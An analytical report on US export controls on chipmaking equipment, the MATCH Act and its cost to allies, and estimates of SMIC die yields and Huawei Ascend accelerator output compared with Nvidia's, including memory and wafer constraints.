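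Servicing matters because SMIC already owns many of the machines it needs. A ban on new sales would slow its expansion but leave its existing lines running. Patel and colleagues think a US licence requirement for all equipment with any US content, including its servicing, could leave existing fabs "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". Their forecast depends on how many spare parts the fabs have stored and how well Chinese engineers can maintain foreign machines.

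The broad proposal would also affect much ordinary chip manufacturing, because fabs use 300 mm wafers for chips at around 90 nm and below, including many used in cars and household appliances. The committee accepts that this could disrupt supply chains and suggests letting suppliers continue to service some older production lines.

### Would controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

ASML has called the proposed American restrictions a terrible idea because they would speed up the development of Chinese tools, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Chinese fabs have less reason to risk their yield on unproven local machines while they can buy from TEL or ASML. Without that option, they would have to buy from local toolmakers.

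The committee replies that China is already trying as hard as it can. Its 2015 industrial plan set targets for domestic lithography machines, years before the main export controls, and its largest state chip fund has raised about $100 billion over three rounds. The committee also argues that narrow controls help Chinese toolmakers, who can replace one type of machine at a time while the rest of the line runs on foreign equipment. Broad controls would make them replace everything at once, with fewer working fabs in which to test their machines.

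Continued sales can help Chinese toolmakers too. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese fabs often place a local machine beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, using the foreign machine's results to improve the local one.

Chinese toolmakers increased their share of their home market from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023. The broad controls began partway through this period, in October 2022, so these figures cannot show whether the controls sped up the growth. Progress varies greatly by type of machine. Patel and colleagues expect the Shanghai company AMEC to take much of the market for some established kinds of etching whatever foreign governments do. But China had no commercially viable immersion lithography scanner when the committee reported, although an affiliate of the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier had built a prototype, which SMIC was reportedly testing.

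A ban's effect on TEL would therefore vary by product. Patel and colleagues give the example of cryogenic etching tools, which makers of advanced flash memory need and only TEL and Lam can supply. If the United States banned only Lam's sales, TEL could take the whole Chinese market for these tools. So Patel and colleagues prefer joint controls on tools that Chinese companies cannot yet copy, while letting foreign companies compete to sell the easier ones.

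### The MATCH Act and the cost to allies

The US Congress is close to adopting part of this programme. The MATCH Act would give allies such as Japan and the Netherlands 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If they did not, the United States would restrict their toolmakers itself. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bill and other chip measures on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

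Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach the measures to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not passed this one by 4 December. The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing by TEL and ASML. Negotiators replaced a complete ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement that companies get US permission. The effect would depend on how freely officials granted licences, as it did with SMIC after 2020.

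The Dutch government objects both to the cost of the MATCH Act and to the United States setting rules for Dutch companies. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill goes "way too far" and that the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The Dutch parliament has also written to Congress, arguing that the bill could damage the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

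ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Supporters of controls argue that toolmakers would find other customers. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, made a similar point in 2022, saying that if China could not expand, companies would build the fabs elsewhere after perhaps a "temporary hiccup".

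Patel and colleagues add that American toolmakers prospered in the two years after the October 2022 controls, but they attribute this mainly to Chinese purchases, so it is weak evidence that a country-wide ban would cost toolmakers little. Demand from the AI boom is better evidence. In October 2026, TEL forecast that its operating profit would rise 87% to ¥1.17 trillion, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026). TEL could probably absorb the loss of some Chinese business more easily while demand is strong than in a slump.

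## Huawei's Ascend accelerators: dies, yield, memory and total compute

SMIC's 7-nm-class wafers add to China's AI computing power mainly through Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which are processors designed for the large amounts of arithmetic that AI models need. Each one combines logic dies, which do the calculating, with memory that supplies them with data. Huawei therefore needs working dies, enough memory for them, and a packaging process that joins the two without damaging either.

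### Two sources of dies

The Ascend 910B has one large logic die, and the 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025, has two in one package. SMIC makes the die on N+2, but TSMC also made it, in violation of US export controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from early 2025, reports that Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than 2 million dies from TSMC. SemiAnalysis later put the total above 2.9 million. The research institute Epoch AI identifies Sophgo as the intermediary and values the wafers at roughly $500 million.

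TechInsights took apart several 910Cs in 2025 and found TSMC dies and older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Notebookcheck reported that TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since halted production. The samples show that Huawei was still using TSMC dies, but not how many other 910Cs contain dies from SMIC. They therefore don't establish the House Select Committee on China's claim, made in a 2025 letter citing the teardown, that Taiwan and South Korea, not China, had made Huawei's flagship chip.

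This stockpile makes Ascend shipments weak evidence of SMIC's output. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascend shipments in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Together these chips contain roughly 2 million dies. CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, so Huawei would have needed up to about 2.7 million dies to make all the chips. TSMC had supplied more than that, by SemiAnalysis's count. SMIC also made Ascend dies in these years, but Huawei could have shipped the same number of chips without SMIC's dies.

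### How yield falls with die size

If defects fall at random across the wafer and each one ruins the die it hits, then:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

The 910B die measures about 665 mm². If 30% of these dies work, the defect density is about 0.18 per cm². At that density, about 82% of dies the size of the Kirin 9000S phone processor (107 mm²) would work, as would 48% of 400 mm² dies.

About 80 of the large dies fit on a wafer. At 30% yield, 24 work, which is enough for twelve 910Cs before packaging losses. The same wafer could instead hold about 490 working Kirin 9000S dies. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that SMIC gave Ascend dies a relatively small share of its capacity because phone processors made better business sense.

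The table applies the model to three possible yields for the 910B die.

| Yield of 665 mm² die | Defects per cm² | Yield of 107 mm² die | Yield of 400 mm² die | 910Cs per wafer, before packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 77% | 38% | 8 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 82% | 48% | 12 |
| 40% | 0.14 | 86% | 58% | 16 |

The model leaves out salvaged dies. Designers often include spare circuits, so a chipmaker can switch off a faulty block and still sell the die, sometimes at lower performance. The model also leaves out differences in how well designs tolerate defects.

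### Published yields

CSIS, citing an unnamed source, reported in early 2025 that about 20% of SMIC's 910B dies were fully functional. The *Financial Times* had reported in February 2025 that the yield on SMIC's AI chips had risen to roughly 40%. CSIS's sources said this was wrong, and CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that worked at reduced performance. Both figures could then be correct, but Huawei's customers have little interest in degraded chips, so the lower figure would be the better guide to how many Ascends Huawei can sell.

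The 20% yield can be checked against CSIS's figure of 50–70% for SMIC's phone processors. If 20% of 665 mm² dies work, the model predicts a yield of about 72% for the 137 mm² Kirin 9020, just above the top of CSIS's range. A 50% yield on the phone chip would imply only about 3% for the Ascend die, far below the 20% estimate.

TSMC's early results at 7 nm were much better than SMIC's. According to CSIS, about 41.5% of Nvidia's accelerator dies had no defects in 2020, even though the die was larger, at 826 mm². This implies about 0.11 defects per cm², less than half the density that CSIS's figure implies for SMIC.

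SMIC's yield has probably improved since then. CSIS expected it to rise well above 20% as SMIC installed more inspection equipment and gained experience from higher production. The later assessments from SemiAnalysis and TechInsights are less specific.

### Smaller dies in the Ascend 950

Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably moved to smaller dies to improve yield, because the 950 depends much more on SMIC than the 910C did. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise describes smaller dies, combined with advanced packaging, as a way for Chinese companies to reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

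About 143 dies of this size fit on a wafer. At a defect density of 0.18 per cm², 69 would work, enough for 34 chips instead of 12. On paper, the 950 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts often use as a benchmark, while Epoch AI's totals imply that the 910C has about 80%. The wafer would still deliver about 1.8 times as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs.

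That gain depends on the process. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 950 on N+3, which is newer than N+2 and may have more defects. If N+3 had twice the defect density in this example, a wafer of 950s would provide slightly less computing power than a wafer of 910Cs on N+2.

### How many Ascends Huawei made in 2025

The lowest prominent estimate came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security. He told a congressional hearing on 12 June 2025 that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him more fully, as referring to "production capacity" of "at or below 200,000". It is unclear from this wording whether he included chips built from TSMC's dies.

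SemiAnalysis called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Its own estimate of 805,000 covers finished chips of every Ascend model, with dies from both TSMC and SMIC. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is almost the same, at 800,000, but Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's data elsewhere in its model, so the two estimates may not be independent.

Kessler's figure is more plausible as an estimate of SMIC's contribution alone. To make 200,000 910Cs from its own dies, at yields of 20–30% and with a quarter of the packages failing, SMIC would have needed about 1,900 to 2,800 wafers a month. CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm production at about 20,000 wafers a month in late 2024, so the 910Cs would have taken about a tenth of that output.

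Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double 910C production to about 600,000 in 2026 and to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. The planned doubling implies 910C production of about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's number. The 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 two-die chips.

### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

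Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expects to produce the same number. That is well below the "few million" 910Cs that, according to the House Select Committee on China, the White House considered when it decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

Epoch AI calculates computing power in H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. The speed ratio is about 0.5 for the 950 and 0.8 for the 910C. Huawei's total is 880,000 H100-equivalents, which the last column below splits using these ratios. The PR and DT are two versions of the 950 with different memory.

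| Chip | Units | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary DRAM, probably Chinese | about 380,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | about 40,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | about 340,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That is about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is on average more than six times as powerful. Huawei's total computing power is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favourable to Huawei.

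Chips with Chinese memory account for about 500,000 of Huawei's H100-equivalents, or roughly 2% of Nvidia's total. This figure is the better measure of what China can make for itself, although production still relies on foreign manufacturing equipment. The other 380,000 depend on foreign memory, and some of the 910Cs may also contain TSMC dies. The smuggling estimate is the weakest part of the table, because Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative.

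### Why memory may be the limit

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM dies. Thousands of fine wires connect each stack to the logic die beside it, so data moves much faster than it would from ordinary memory. With slower memory, the logic die would be idle much of the time.

SemiAnalysis argues that HBM limits Ascend production more than SMIC does. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, and Chinese companies obtained about 13 million in total, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei could supply with memory. It also notes that China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls in trade talks, but did not ask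 for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

SemiAnalysis forecast that the DRAM maker CXMT would produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI similarly estimates that Chinese HBM would be enough for 240,000 chips. Its total for Huawei is much higher because some foreign memory remained at the start of 2026 and because Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM.

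The 950PR is for prefill, the first stage of answering a request, in which an AI model processes the whole prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. The second stage, decode, needs faster memory because the model repeatedly reads its parameters from memory as it generates its answer piece by piece. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C's. Huawei reserves HBM for the 950DT, which reaches 4 terabytes a second and is better suited to decode. SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, so it may have underestimated the value of using different chips for the two stages.

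### Why wafers may be the limit

Other evidence points to a shortage of SMIC's wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint than Chinese companies' ability to design chips. The House Select Committee on China cites a November 2025 report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, has said that China's advanced chip capacity cannot meet demand for both phones and AI chips, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026).

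A rough test of the two claims assumes that SMIC makes every die in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, at a defect density of 0.18 per cm², and that a quarter of the chips fail in packaging. The 950s would need about 41,000 wafers and the 910Cs about 48,000, or 7,400 a month in total. Processors for 60 million phones, at 140 mm² each, would need another 14,000 a month. Huawei would then use just under half of the 45,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to reach by the end of 2025, and would run out of memory before it ran out of wafers.

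The answer changes if SMIC's working capacity is much lower. At the 20,000 wafers a month that CSIS reported for late 2024, Huawei alone would need more than the whole supply. So the disagreement is largely about how much SMIC has expanded.

The limit on chip production can also differ between companies. Huawei gets priority on SMIC's production lines, so it is likely to run short of HBM before it runs short of wafers. A smaller designer such as Cambricon may struggle to get either. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei takes 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, which would leave little for other designers.

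Prices do not show whether memory or logic dies limit Ascend production. Huxiu reports that quotes for the 950DT rose by 20–50% in two months, mainly because HBM became more expensive. But the price of the 950PR, which Epoch AI thinks contains no HBM, also rose from about ¥60,000 to more than ¥80,000 during 2026. Higher prices for ordinary memory or a shortage of logic dies could explain that increase.

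HBM should become less of a constraint as CXMT expands. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could then make chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s a year, according to Epoch AI. That would still be about 1% of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia's chips are improving too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold.

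### Large clusters and weaker software

Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72. The House Select Committee on China accepts that Huawei's system is faster than Nvidia's, but notes that it needs more than five times as many chips. Connecting chips lets customers run larger jobs but doesn't increase the chips' total computing power.

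Larger clusters are also harder to use well. CloudMatrix 384 and NVL72 let every chip communicate at full speed at the same time, but the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which connects up to 8,192 chips, cannot. Its neighbouring chips have fast links, but traffic between distant ones passes through shared parts of the network that can become congested. The SuperPoD's performance therefore depends on whether software can confine the heaviest communication to neighbouring chips.

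Software is a weakness for Huawei because most AI developers use Nvidia's CUDA tools and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. According to CSIS, DeepSeek found that a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance when running finished models, while its specifications imply about 80%. If Huawei's other chips fell short by a similar proportion, the gap with Nvidia would be wider than the H100-equivalents suggest.

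The software for Ascend chips is improving. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek has released tools that let developers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Ascend chips, which makes switching easier. Huawei counts 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

### Huawei's plans and supply

In September 2026 Huawei said it would launch the Ascend 960DT, the training version, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The 960DT is three quarters ahead of the earlier plan (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). A system of 4,096 Ascend 960s would deliver up to 8 exaflops at 8-bit precision (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026), or about 2 petaflops per chip, roughly the same as an H100.

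Huawei originally planned to connect 15,488 chips in this system. Experts quoted in SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) attribute the cut to shortages of manufacturing capacity and HBM. Networking problems could also explain the cut, since a smaller system is easier to build and run.

Demand does not limit Huawei's Ascend sales. Liang reported in August 2026 that the 910C had sold out (*Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). According to Huxiu, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China by Huawei's own data, but that supply fell far short of domestic demand. Export controls have kept most of Nvidia's data-centre chips out of China, so overtaking Nvidia there is a modest achievement.

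The 960DT will put more strain on the scarce supply of HBM. It has 288 GB, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), three times as much as the 96 GB version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. Its computing power is only about twice as high, so each gigabyte would support about a third less computing power than in the 950DT.
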